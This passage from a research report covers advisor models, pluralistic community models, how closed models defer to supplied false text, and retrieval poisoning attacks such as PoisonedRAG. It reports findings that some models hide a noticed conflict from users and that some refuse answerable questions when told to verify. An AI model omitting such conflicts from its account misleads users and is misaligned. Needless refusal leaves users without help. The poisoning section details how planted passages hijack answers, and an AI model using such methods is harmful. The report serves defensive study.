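The tax result is the most striking but also the least secure. The benchmark has only 100 problems at the level used, which is its easiest, and 75 of them went into training, leaving 25 for the test. GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 percentage points therefore corresponds to between four and five more correct returns. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests they are averages over repeated runs. Repeating the test evens out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make the 25 returns more representative of tax returns in general.

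The coding result covers 49 issues in a single software library. The trained advisor did not change the share of issues that either Gemini model resolved. The paper's abstract gives a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but a fall from 31.7 to 26.3 steps is a 17% reduction. The 24.6% figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The advisors helped only after training, and untrained ones made results worse. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax score by almost 13 points, even in the three-step variant, where the draft was supposed to protect against this. On the coding tasks, the untrained advisor saved even more steps than the trained one, but the share of issues that Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. A deployer who uses an off-the-shelf small model to advise a closed one should expect similar declines. Agrawal and colleagues confirm this with newer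 models, finding that untrained advice from Qwen3-8B lowered the average scores of both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks they used.

An advisor trained for 20 rounds on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's score. Asawa and colleagues explain that closed models are already good at this kind of mathematics. Advisors trained for other tasks did not lower the MATH-500 score, whereas fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities.

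The advisors did best at learning personal taste. In one experiment, the closed model had to write reviews for five named people, each with a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words that the prompt did not mention. The reward was

1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

where L is the review's length and P the preferred length. A review of 20 words for someone who wants 10 earns 0.5. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.94 with a trained advisor. When the researchers extended the test to 100 people, it scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a prompt that listed everyone's preference and 0.85 with an advisor. But GPT-4o mini is weak by present standards, and a deployer who already knows the preferences should first try listing them for a current model.

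To measure how much performance is lost without access to the weights, the researchers compared using an advisor with training the answering model itself by reinforcement learning. They used an open model, Qwen2.5 7B. Its translation score rose from 31.2 to 39.0 with a 3-billion-parameter advisor and to 42.4 with direct training, so the advisor gave about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Two studies from autumn 2026 ran larger tests. Agrawal and colleagues, at Google and the University of Southern California, trained advisors in much the same way as Advisor Models and tested them on 320 tasks that require calling software tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 54.9% to 58.9%. These gains of about four points are probably a better guide to what a deployer can expect than the 18-point gain on taxes. Claude scored slightly higher, 60.4%,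 when the advice came from a second copy of Claude that had not been trained to advise.

The team then improved the training by selecting which corrections to learn from. After a failed task, a language model can suggest what the advisor should have written at each point, but many sensible suggestions would have changed nothing. If an agent already searches for flights competently and fails only because it guesses the passenger's identifier, better advice on searching would not help. The researchers therefore had the advisor compute the probability of the closed model's recorded response with and without the advice, and trained mainly on corrections to advice that made a large difference. They used the advisor's own probabilities because the provider withholds the closed model's. This raised the scores to 67.8% for Gemini and 63.1% for Claude, while training on the same number of randomly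 chosen corrections helped much less.

Koyluoglu worked on a financial research agent made by Samaya AI, which also conducted the study. On 220 questions written by experts, an advisor with 8 billion parameters raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. It also raised the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's own high-effort setting met 56.0% of the criteria at $1.81 per question.

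### Moving an advisor to another closed model

An advisor trained with one provider's model can also help another provider's model. When Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the coding advisor they had trained with a Gemini model, the average number of steps fell from 8.1 to 7.1. The review advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised the reward of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.43 to 0.84. The translation advisor raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 40.2 to 45.1.

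The advice mostly still works with a different company's model, which is evidence against one worrying explanation of the gains. An advisor that trains against a single closed model could find odd strings of words that happen to trigger good answers from that model and mean nothing to any other. The researchers conclude that the advice is interpretable and insightful. That goes a little further than the evidence, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some quirks. Transfer also doesn't show that the advice is true, because several models can act on the same false statement.

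The gains shrink when an advisor moves to a new model. In translation, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6, as GPT-5 had much less left to learn about Kalamang. In the review task, GPT-5 had more room to improve but did not quite match GPT-4o mini's final score, because the advisor had adapted its wording to the weaker model. Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that an advisor trained with Gemini helps Claude, and vice versa, but less than an advisor trained with the model it advises. When a provider retires a model, a deployer can therefore keep using the advisor temporarily but should plan to retrain it.

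Transfer to new tasks is weaker than transfer to new models. On four benchmarks not used in training, ordinary reward training improved the closed models by less than one point on average. The version with selected corrections improved them by 2.7 to 3.6 points.

### What readable advice reveals

Anyone can read an advisor's output and see what it has learned to do, which is an advantage over a fine-tuned model. In an example from Asawa and colleagues, the coding advisor responded to a bug report before training with a four-part plan and a guess at the solution. After training, it saved steps by recommending a single command that searches the code for the relevant word.

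The review examples are more ambiguous. A person called Matei wants ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words and cited an invented taste for "detailed analysis". After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words and referred to "Matei's preference for concise, straightforward reviews". The length is now right, but the preference for straightforwardness is still invented, because the reward depended only on length. A reader could not tell from the advice which part of the description was unfounded.

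This follows from the way advisors learn. The reward depends on the closed model's final answer, and no step checks whether the advice is true. If a false sentence leads to better scores, training makes it more likely, and if it makes no difference, training does little to remove it. The answer itself is checked only for the qualities the reward covers. In another experiment, the closed model wrote worked maths solutions for students with different tastes. The reward was 1 if the solution suited both of a student's preferences, 0.4 if it suited one and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the mathematics was correct. The researchers tested correctness separately and found no decline, but a deployer who skipped such a test would not know whether correctness had declined.

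A single piece of advice also shows only what the advisor wrote for one input. The rule that produces the advice is in the advisor's weights, so someone who wants to know how the advisor treats Matei in general has to collect its advice on many requests. The closed model may have given the same answer without the advice, so readers can tell whether the advice mattered only by comparing answers with and without it.

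Koyluoglu instead restricts the advisor to filling in a form. The advisor chooses from fixed lists of strategies, data sources and instructions, and a program turns the choices into text. The finance version has 103 possible instructions, such as covering every company the question names, and a deployer can read them all before the system goes into use. The instructions came from an analysis of the agent's past failures. None may contain a name, date or figure, to keep correct answers from the training data out of the advice. The restricted advice still helped. In a test on separate questions, the agent met 69.3% of the essential criteria with full advice, 62.6% when the researchers left out the instructions and 63.0% with no advice.

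General instructions are not always enough. In a simulated web shop, telling a small open model to click every required option did not help, but naming the button, such as "x-large" for size, raised its score by 8.9 points. The shopping form therefore has fields that the advisor fills with words from the customer's request.

Designers can choose whether people can read the small model's guidance. Li, Peng and colleagues proposed, for future work, a "machine language" between the small model and the large one, which might convey guidance better than text that people find natural. A reward based only on task success does not favor readable guidance. Even when users can read the guidance, they may not be able to judge it.

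### Six community models in one answer

People usually agree on the goal of steering towards a method or style, such as a correct tax return, but they disagree about what a good answer is when values are involved. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training of language models on human preferences produces a kind of average opinion. They propose attaching a set of "community models" to the closed model. The design is similar to that of Knowledge Card, which Feng also led, but the added models supply viewpoints instead of facts.

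The researchers took Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained six versions of it with LoRA adapters. Three learned from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three from Reddit posts with the same leanings. Each version writes a comment on the user's question, and the closed model uses the comments in one of three modes:

- **Overton.** The name refers to the range of views that the public considers acceptable. The closed model receives all six comments and combines them into one answer.
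- **Steerable.** The user or deployer names an attribute, such as a religion or a political party. The closed model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases the answer on that comment alone.
- **Distributional.** The goal is to match how opinion divides in a population. The closed model answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time with a different comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities.

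The average in the last mode is a weighted sum:

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the closed model's probability distribution over the possible answers after reading comment i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose there are three communities, and the probability of "agree" is 0.8 after reading the first community's comment, 0.5 after the second and 0.2 after the third. Equal weights give 0.50, an evenly divided public. With the same models and comments, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.59, a clear majority.

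Whoever runs the system, normally the deployer in a product, sets these weights. The paper suggests basing them on population figures, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. Its experiments used equal weights. Equal weights are also a decision, because they give Reddit as much influence as the news media and each political leaning a third of the total. Choosing the communities matters even more, since any group without a model has a weight of zero.

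The other two modes have no explicit weights, so the closed model has more influence on the answer. In Overton mode, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer on average, and 33.8% of the answer's sentences contained nothing from the comments. Reddit comments were reflected more often than news comments (57.7% against 44.7%). In steerable mode, the closed model picks a comment based on its own representation of a given group's views.

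Distributional mode also has the practical problem that it requires token probabilities, which the main providers now mostly withhold. A deployer could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but the cost would rise with the number of queries.

### Better coverage of values, except in healthcare

The researchers tested Overton mode on about 3,100 situations, each with a list of relevant values, and had a language model check what share of those values an answer reflected. That share rose from 17.1% to 29.4% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and from 19.3% to 36.3% with the 70B version. It fell slightly with the 7B version, so the main model has to be good enough to summarise six comments.

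Steerable mode raised ChatGPT's accuracy in classifying whether a given value supports or opposes an action from 60.0% to 73.0%. With a simple instruction to consider diverse values, accuracy was 65.9%. The improvement was smaller, from 53.1% to 56.4%, in predicting a given group's most common answer to questions from American opinion surveys.

In distributional mode, the researchers compared the system's answers with surveys from many countries using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. ChatGPT's distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Averaged over the models tested, the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from community models trained mostly on American text. Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African or Asian culture reduced the distance for countries in those regions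 by a further 5% to 7%, without worsening the results for other countries. This is the best evidence for the modular design, because the researchers didn't have to retrain the rest of the system.

The main challenge to these results comes from medicine. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used Modular Pluralism as a baseline on VITAL, a collection of health dilemmas and survey questions. In Overton mode, it covered fewer values than the plain model for six of the seven main models tested. ChatGPT covered 26.7% of the values on its own and 18.1% with the community models. A plausible reason is that community models trained on political news and Reddit threads add little of use on topics such as end-of-life care, but their comments still take up room in the answer.

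Zhong and colleagues replaced the fixed communities with six characters that a language model invents for each case, each with a core value, ethical framework and role, such as a public health official concerned with collective wellbeing. Their system, EthosAgents, covered more values than the plain model in five of seven comparisons, but ChatGPT and Gemma-7B did better without it. The invented characters also have no link to a real community, whereas the original models learned from text that people had written.

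The same team reran the original Overton test with Llama 2 13B and reported 30.0% for EthosAgents against 22.2% for Modular Pluralism. But the original paper had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with that model on nearly the same situations. Differences in settings may explain the gap, but for now it is uncertain whether invented characters do better outside medicine.

All these coverage figures measure only whether an answer mentions a value, not whether members of the community would recognise the comment as theirs. *Modular Pluralism* warns that a badly chosen set of models could reinforce stereotypes, and that hateful groups could add their own model.

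Later papers propose alternatives to the merging step. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives without a separate summarising model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests showing users the different voices separately so they can dispute each one. Showing Modular Pluralism's comments this way would need no new training, and users would also see the half of the comments that the closed model now leaves out.

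## When a closed model follows supplied text over its own knowledge

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this a context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from an intra-memory conflict, in which the training texts contradict each other. Knowledge Card's election test depended on context-memory conflicts, since Codex often had to replace its own answer with the name in the card's text.

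Each switch was a correction only if the card was right. A card with an outdated or invented result would have created the same kind of conflict, and Codex could not check either version against the actual vote. A module can correct a closed model only to the extent that the model accepts supplied answers over its own, and a false source can mislead it to the same extent, whether the error is accidental or planted.

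### One false sentence, presented in different ways

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often recent models give way. The experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a flat statement of a wrong answer, chosen at random from answers of the same kind. For an obscure film by the director Gus Trikonis, for example, the statement named David Nutter as the director. Three closed and two open models answered the questions under several conditions, in 9,970 calls altogether:

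- **Sentence only.** The model received the false sentence and then the question.
- **Own answer first.** The conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer. A new message announced that a source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.
- **Own knowledge.** On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

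The first column below gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without any supplied text. The other columns give the percentage on which it adopted the false answer.

| Model | Correct alone | Sentence only | Own answer first | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
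| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer almost every time. Gemini rarely rejected the false answer, even after giving its own, but it could when told to, so its deference looks like a default that a deployer can change.

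The figures in the last column seem to leave out answers that matched neither the false sentence nor the model's earlier answer. The paper's breakdown by type of question implies that, of all 100 questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude adopted the false answer on 5, Gemini on 6, Llama on 41 and DeepSeek on 63. It also suggests that about a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's matched neither source. Some of these may be refusals or hedges, and others may be scoring errors, since the program that compared the answers could miss short surnames. The instruction usually stopped the closed models from repeating the false sentence, but it did not always restore their original answers.

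Adding a reminder of the model's earlier answer to the message containing the false sentence did little to stop the closed models from following that sentence. GPT-5.5 still followed it 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat such a reminder as more text from the user, but treat an answer in their own turn of the conversation as a commitment.

How well known a fact is also matters once the model has committed itself. Jeripity Venkata used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a measure of how often a model had met the fact in training. With its own answer first, Claude adopted the false answer on 95.3% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71.7% of the best-known third. GPT-5.5 went from 94.6% to 71.0%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for famous facts, but its table assigns that figure to obscure ones.) A regression described the trend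 as

log [p / (1 − p)] = α + β log(v + 1)

where p is the probability of adopting the false answer and v the number of page views. The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm, about 2.7 times as many views if the logarithm is natural, therefore cut the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%.

### Why earlier studies found both stubborn and compliant models

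Older experiments produced seemingly contradictory results. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that they followed one about 96% of the time. The first team swapped one name for another in a real passage, so the rest of the passage still described the original person. The second team used fluent passages written to support the false answer throughout, which left no inconsistency for the models to detect.

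Xie and colleagues also found that when the models saw evidence for both answers, they tended to resist the supplied answer and follow the passage that agreed with their training. This resembles the condition in which a model has already given its own answer, because in both cases the trained answer is in the context and can compete with the supplied one. Other differences depend on the task. In a study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible conflicting text.

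Jeripity Venkata proposes that the quality of the text matters most when it stands alone, that the model's familiarity with the fact matters most when both answers are present, and that an explicit instruction can override both. The evidence for the last two claims is good. The explanation of the 47% and 96% figures is less secure, because this experiment used only short assertions and never compared coherent with incoherent passages on the same questions. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) fills part of this gap. On its hardest set of false claims, GPT-5's average belief score stayed below 2 without refined evidence and reached 3.91 after three rounds of refinement.

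### Better-known facts and longer documents

In the PopQA experiment, the models followed the false sentence even on many questions they had answered correctly by themselves. With the one-line reminder, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had got right alone, and Claude on 93.2%. Llama was more selective, following the sentence on 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. The models often didn't know the correct answer, and it is reasonable to accept a stated director for an obscure film. Even GPT-5.5 was wrong on 38% of the questions by itself.

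Single invented sentences also differ from what a retriever returns. Augenstein reports that synthetic tests exaggerate the importance of knowledge conflicts, which are rare in text retrieved for real claims. How often a model follows a false sentence therefore does not measure how often a working product gives false answers. Augenstein's group also found that models gave up facts that never change more easily than facts that change often, which is the opposite of what a module meant to update a model needs. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but PopQA contains mostly stable facts.

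Newer models and harder material produce similar results. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had a language model write a convincing document for a wrong answer to each. In multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude answered from their own knowledge more often than the others. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user.

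When the same researchers embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude refused more often. All five models caught absurd claims much more often than plausible ones, flagging nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which users are also least likely to catch.

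In a much larger test, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) put 10,932 medical questions to 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding one false sentence in support of a wrong option reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% and made 51.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Knowledge alone gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest score without false text (83.5%) but lost 65.0% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. False claims framed as guidelines or other official documents did the most damage.

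A true statement next to the false one helped considerably. When the models in the medical test saw a sentence supporting each option, including the right one, they lost only 18.7% of their correct answers, and the stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10%. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect for notes that several AI agents share. Models that had to rely on these notes alone repeated a false one as fact in 97% to 99% of cases if nothing contradicted it. With a true note beside it, they gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, but this rose to 42% when there were three or more false notes and one true one.

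This gives deployers a reason to retrieve several independent sources instead of the single best match. None of these tests included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, so the exact rates for the newest models are uncertain.

### Contested opinions

Supplied text also affects models' answers to questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, on subjects from gun control to school uniforms, with about 1,000 human-written arguments for one side or the other. They asked models to choose a side, first without arguments and then with arguments that were all for one side, three to one in its favor, or evenly split. Five models answered on all the issues, and four others on the ten issues that divided the first five most.

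All nine models moved towards the arguments they received. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal 100% of the time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. A single dissenting argument could have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, negatively when it read only criticism, but only 6.7% of the time after the researchers added one argument in the law's favour.

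The researchers summarised each model's "open-mindedness" on an issue as

(100 / 9) × Σ w · |p − p₀| · F

where p₀ is the share of answers in favour without arguments and p the share with a given set of arguments. F is 1 if the majority of answers changed sides and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 3 for an even balance. The scores look low, from 5.19 to 7.14 on the full set of issues, with Claude Opus 4 at the top. But the scale is misleading. A model that began wholly in favour and always sided with the majority of the arguments would score only about 33, because arguments for a position it already holds cannot make it change sides.

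Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position on political questions, for example in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. The refusals disappeared once the prompt included arguments, even equally balanced ones. A restriction that a deployer observes when testing the model alone may therefore not hold once a module is added. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts forced a choice between two positions, which would exaggerate the shifts compared with an open answer. Even so, the results help explain why the comments in *Modular Pluralism* could change a closed model's answers on questions of value, and why it matters who writes those comments.

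### When supplied text raises accuracy

A simple calculation shows what a high rate of following means for factual questions. Let f be the share of questions on which the model follows the supplied text, r the share on which the text is right, and a the model's accuracy when it answers alone. Then

accuracy = f · r + (1 − f) · a

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on its own and follows supplied text 98% of the time. If the text is right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.70, or 89.6%, which is almost 20 points higher than on its own. If the text is right only 60% of the time, accuracy is 60.2%, almost 10 points lower than without the text.

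Supplied text changes the model's accuracy by f · (r − a). It therefore helps if the source is right more often than the model, and f determines only the size of the gain or loss. An unchanged source can start to lower accuracy when the model improves. If the deployer replaces the model with one that is right 92% of the time, the source that is right 90% of the time lowers the new model's accuracy to 90.0%. A deployer should therefore test the source and the model separately on the product's own questions, and repeat the tests after each change of model.

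The formula assumes that whether the model follows the text is independent of whether the text is right and of whether the model would have been right alone. This assumption makes little difference when the model follows the text 98% of the time. However well or badly the model chose its few refusals, its accuracy with the weaker source would still be between 58% and 62%. The assumption matters a great deal at lower rates, and it does not quite hold in the experiments. Models resist more when they know a fact well, and they catch implausible text more often than plausible text.

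### Why a more sceptical model is not enough

The obvious reply is that a model should simply trust supplied text less. To test it, the rate of following has to be split in two. Let t be the rate for true text and u the rate for false text. If the model is right equally often alone on both kinds of question, then

accuracy = r · [t + (1 − t) · a] + (1 − r) · (1 − u) · a

The table applies this to three imaginary models, each right 70% of the time alone.

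| Behaviour | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 98% of all text | 89.6% | 60.2% |
| Follows 50% of all text | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Follows all true text and 50% of false text | 93.5% | 74.0% |

Being sceptical of all supplied text gains the model about 5 points with the bad source but loses it almost 10 with the good one. This scepticism is most harmful for new facts, where the model alone is nearly always wrong. For example, in the election races that incumbents did not win, almost every time Codex rejected a supplied answer, it would have missed a correction. Only the model in the last row improves with both sources, and it needs some way to tell true text from false.

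Chen, Qian and colleagues measured this trade-off on a real model in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026). They call it "context compliance" when retrieved text overrides the model's own knowledge. In their harshest test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a common misconception as its only retrieved text on each of 500 questions and answered 15.0% correctly. They ran no comparison without the text, so it is unclear how much of the failure the text caused.

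The researchers then had the model state the answer the text implied and the answer it would give from its own knowledge, compare them, and identify the claim responsible for any difference before deciding. Accuracy on the misconceptions rose to 62.0%. In a separate test with 2,250 questions, each with an original and a corrupted passage, the procedure raised accuracy on the corrupted passages from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on the originals from 84.9% to 67.2%. On these figures, the procedure raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages are corrupted, and few deployers would knowingly use such a source.

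A simpler instruction to verify the supplied text has similar drawbacks. *FutureBench* (2026) tested it on events that happened after the models were trained, about which the models knew almost nothing. Claude 3.7 adopted fewer false answers, but of the 247 responses that no longer did so, 243 were refusals to answer and only four were correct. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. GPT-5.1 hardly changed and still adopted more than 91% of the false answers, while OpenAI's o4-mini adopted more of them than without the instruction.

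Part of the difficulty is that models usually judge whether a text answers the question, which is easier than judging whether it is true. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small open models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the relevant passage was missing, but 41.6% when the passage was included with a false answer in it. Better wording in the source doesn't solve the problem either. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found a way of phrasing updates that made models much more likely to adopt them, but the phrasing worked nearly as well for false updates.

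Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no fixed rule for choosing between text and memory can be best everywhere. If products differ only in how often their sources are right, the expected score of any fixed rule changes linearly with source reliability, from its score on false texts to its score on true ones, as in the accuracy formula above. A system that knows how reliable its source is can use the best rule for that reliability, so it never scores below any fixed rule. The size of the disagreement between text and memory cannot replace this knowledge, because a wrong text and a wrong memory can produce the same disagreement.

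Their own system asks the deployer to state how often the source is right. It also has the model write down what it knows about the supplied facts before it answers, several times over, on the principle that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it guesses. A small trained program estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct. For answers that come from the text, it then adjusts the odds:

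P′ / (1 − P′) = P / (1 − P) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π is the stated reliability of the source and π₀ is the reliability in the training data, which was 0.25. If the deployer states that the source is right 90% of the time, an answer's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.96. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 0.5 and otherwise abstains.

Pham and Tran tested this on the open models Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.1 8B, with true and false versions of the same supplied facts. The system scored up to 26 points higher than the best fixed method at some mixtures of the two, and never significantly lower, counting a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. On questions Qwen could answer alone, it recovered the right answer from 67.0% of the false contexts when it wrote down its knowledge, compared with 8.2% when it simply read the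 text and answered. This agrees with the PopQA experiment, where stating an answer first made most models more resistant. But the probabilities were badly calibrated on ordinary passages, which differ from the database facts used in training, so a deployer would need labelled examples from the product.

Providers could also train models to be selective about which supplied text they trust. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training only on misleading text can teach a model to distrust everything, so it adds training examples in which the supplied text is right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) rewards models both for resisting wrong arguments and for accepting right ones. Outsiders cannot train a closed model this way, but they can measure both abilities before choosing a model.

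All these methods need a model with some relevant knowledge to check the text against. When the model does not know the answer, accuracy depends almost entirely on the supplied text. On 1,000 questions about housing law, Qwen by itself was wrong 60% of the time, and Pham and Tran's system scored 2.0 points, compared with 11.4 for reading the supplied text and answering.

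## Retrieval poisoning: false content in the sources

Retrieval poisoning means placing false or manipulative content in a corpus so that the retriever fetches it and the model relies on it. Closed models usually base their answers on even a single false sentence in their context, so an attacker can succeed by influencing what the retriever finds, without modifying the model.

A poisoned passage can look exactly like an honest error. In the library example, a staff member might forget to delete an old renewal rule, or an outsider might add a notice with an invented closing date. The chatbot gives a wrong answer either way. But an attacker chooses the question and the wrong answer, and can rewrite the text when a defence blocks it, so counting the honest errors in a corpus is a poor way to estimate the damage an attacker could do.

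Retrieval poisoning does not change the model's weights, so the deployer can undo it by deleting the false passage once someone has found it. With poisoned training data, the model learns the falsehood in its weights, and the deployer cannot remove it. A knowledge card trained on false text has the same problem on a smaller scale. Prompt injection also uses supplied text, but that text contains an instruction. A poisoned passage contains only a false claim, such as a wrong date, so a filter that searches for commands will not flag it.

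### Two conditions for success

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented the first systematic attack of this kind at the security conference USENIX Security. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for example "Tim Cook" as the head of OpenAI. Two things must then happen. The retriever has to fetch the planted passage for that question, and the model has to adopt the passage's claim. Both conditions appear in the definition of the attack success rate:

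success rate = (1/M) Σ 1[f(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

Here Q₁ to Q_M are the target questions, and Rᵢ is the wrong answer the attacker wants for question Qᵢ. D is the original corpus, G is the set of planted passages, and E is the set of k passages that the retriever fetches from D and G combined. The model f answers from E, and the bracket equals 1 if its answer is Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. G can affect the answer only through E, and only if f relies on the planted claim.

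The experiments confirm that neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, texts that the retriever almost always fetched but that did not support a different answer succeeded at most 3% of the time. Texts tuned only to change the model's answer never reached its context and succeeded 2% of the time.

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* cannot read the corpus, query the closed model or see its weights, but can add five passages to the corpus for each target question. In the first version of the attack, they also know nothing about the retriever. In the second, they have the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a deployer uses a public encoder. The table gives results for the first version. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, and MS-MARCO questions were typed by people into a search engine. The retriever gave the model five passages per question.

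| Question set | Passages in the corpus | Retrieved passages that were planted | Success with GPT-4 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 93% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 92% | 89–96% |

Access to the retriever's weights usually made little difference. The scoring program counted any response containing the wrong answer as a success for the attack, which slightly exaggerated the success rates for some models. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions by hand, they put the attack's success rate at 92% instead of 97%.

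### Why a large corpus gives little protection

Five planted passages are only 0.0005% of a corpus of a million documents, but they can fill a context that holds five passages. The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, so passages on other subjects do not displace the planted ones. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of the English Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, and the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

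The same arithmetic makes the attack hard to notice. Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% brought up a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. A deployer testing the chatbot on a general sample of questions would see normal accuracy.

Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not stop it. With 50 passages in the context, at most five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that *PoisonedRAG* works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. The two findings are compatible, since most of the 50 passages may not address the question, and five planted ones can still outnumber one or two that give the correct answer.

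More elaborate systems lowered the attack's success rate, but not to near zero. Two retrieval systems that assess the relevance of what they fetch still gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time. Checking relevance was a poor defense because the planted passages were relevant. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the attacker's answer 52% to 72% of the time.

Later work has changed both the retrieval system and the model. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together before choosing among them, cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%. The paper's own stronger attack still got past the reranker. Frontier models resist such attacks unevenly. In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), a single planted passage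 among the five retrieved led GPT-5.5 to give the attacker's answer in 29% to 91% of attempts, depending on the attack and the question set.

### Variants by goal and point of entry

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 studies published up to April 2026 and divides attackers' goals into three kinds. Attacks on integrity change what the system outputs, attacks on availability make it refuse or fail to answer, and attacks on confidentiality extract private content from the corpus. Retrieval poisoning serves the first two goals.

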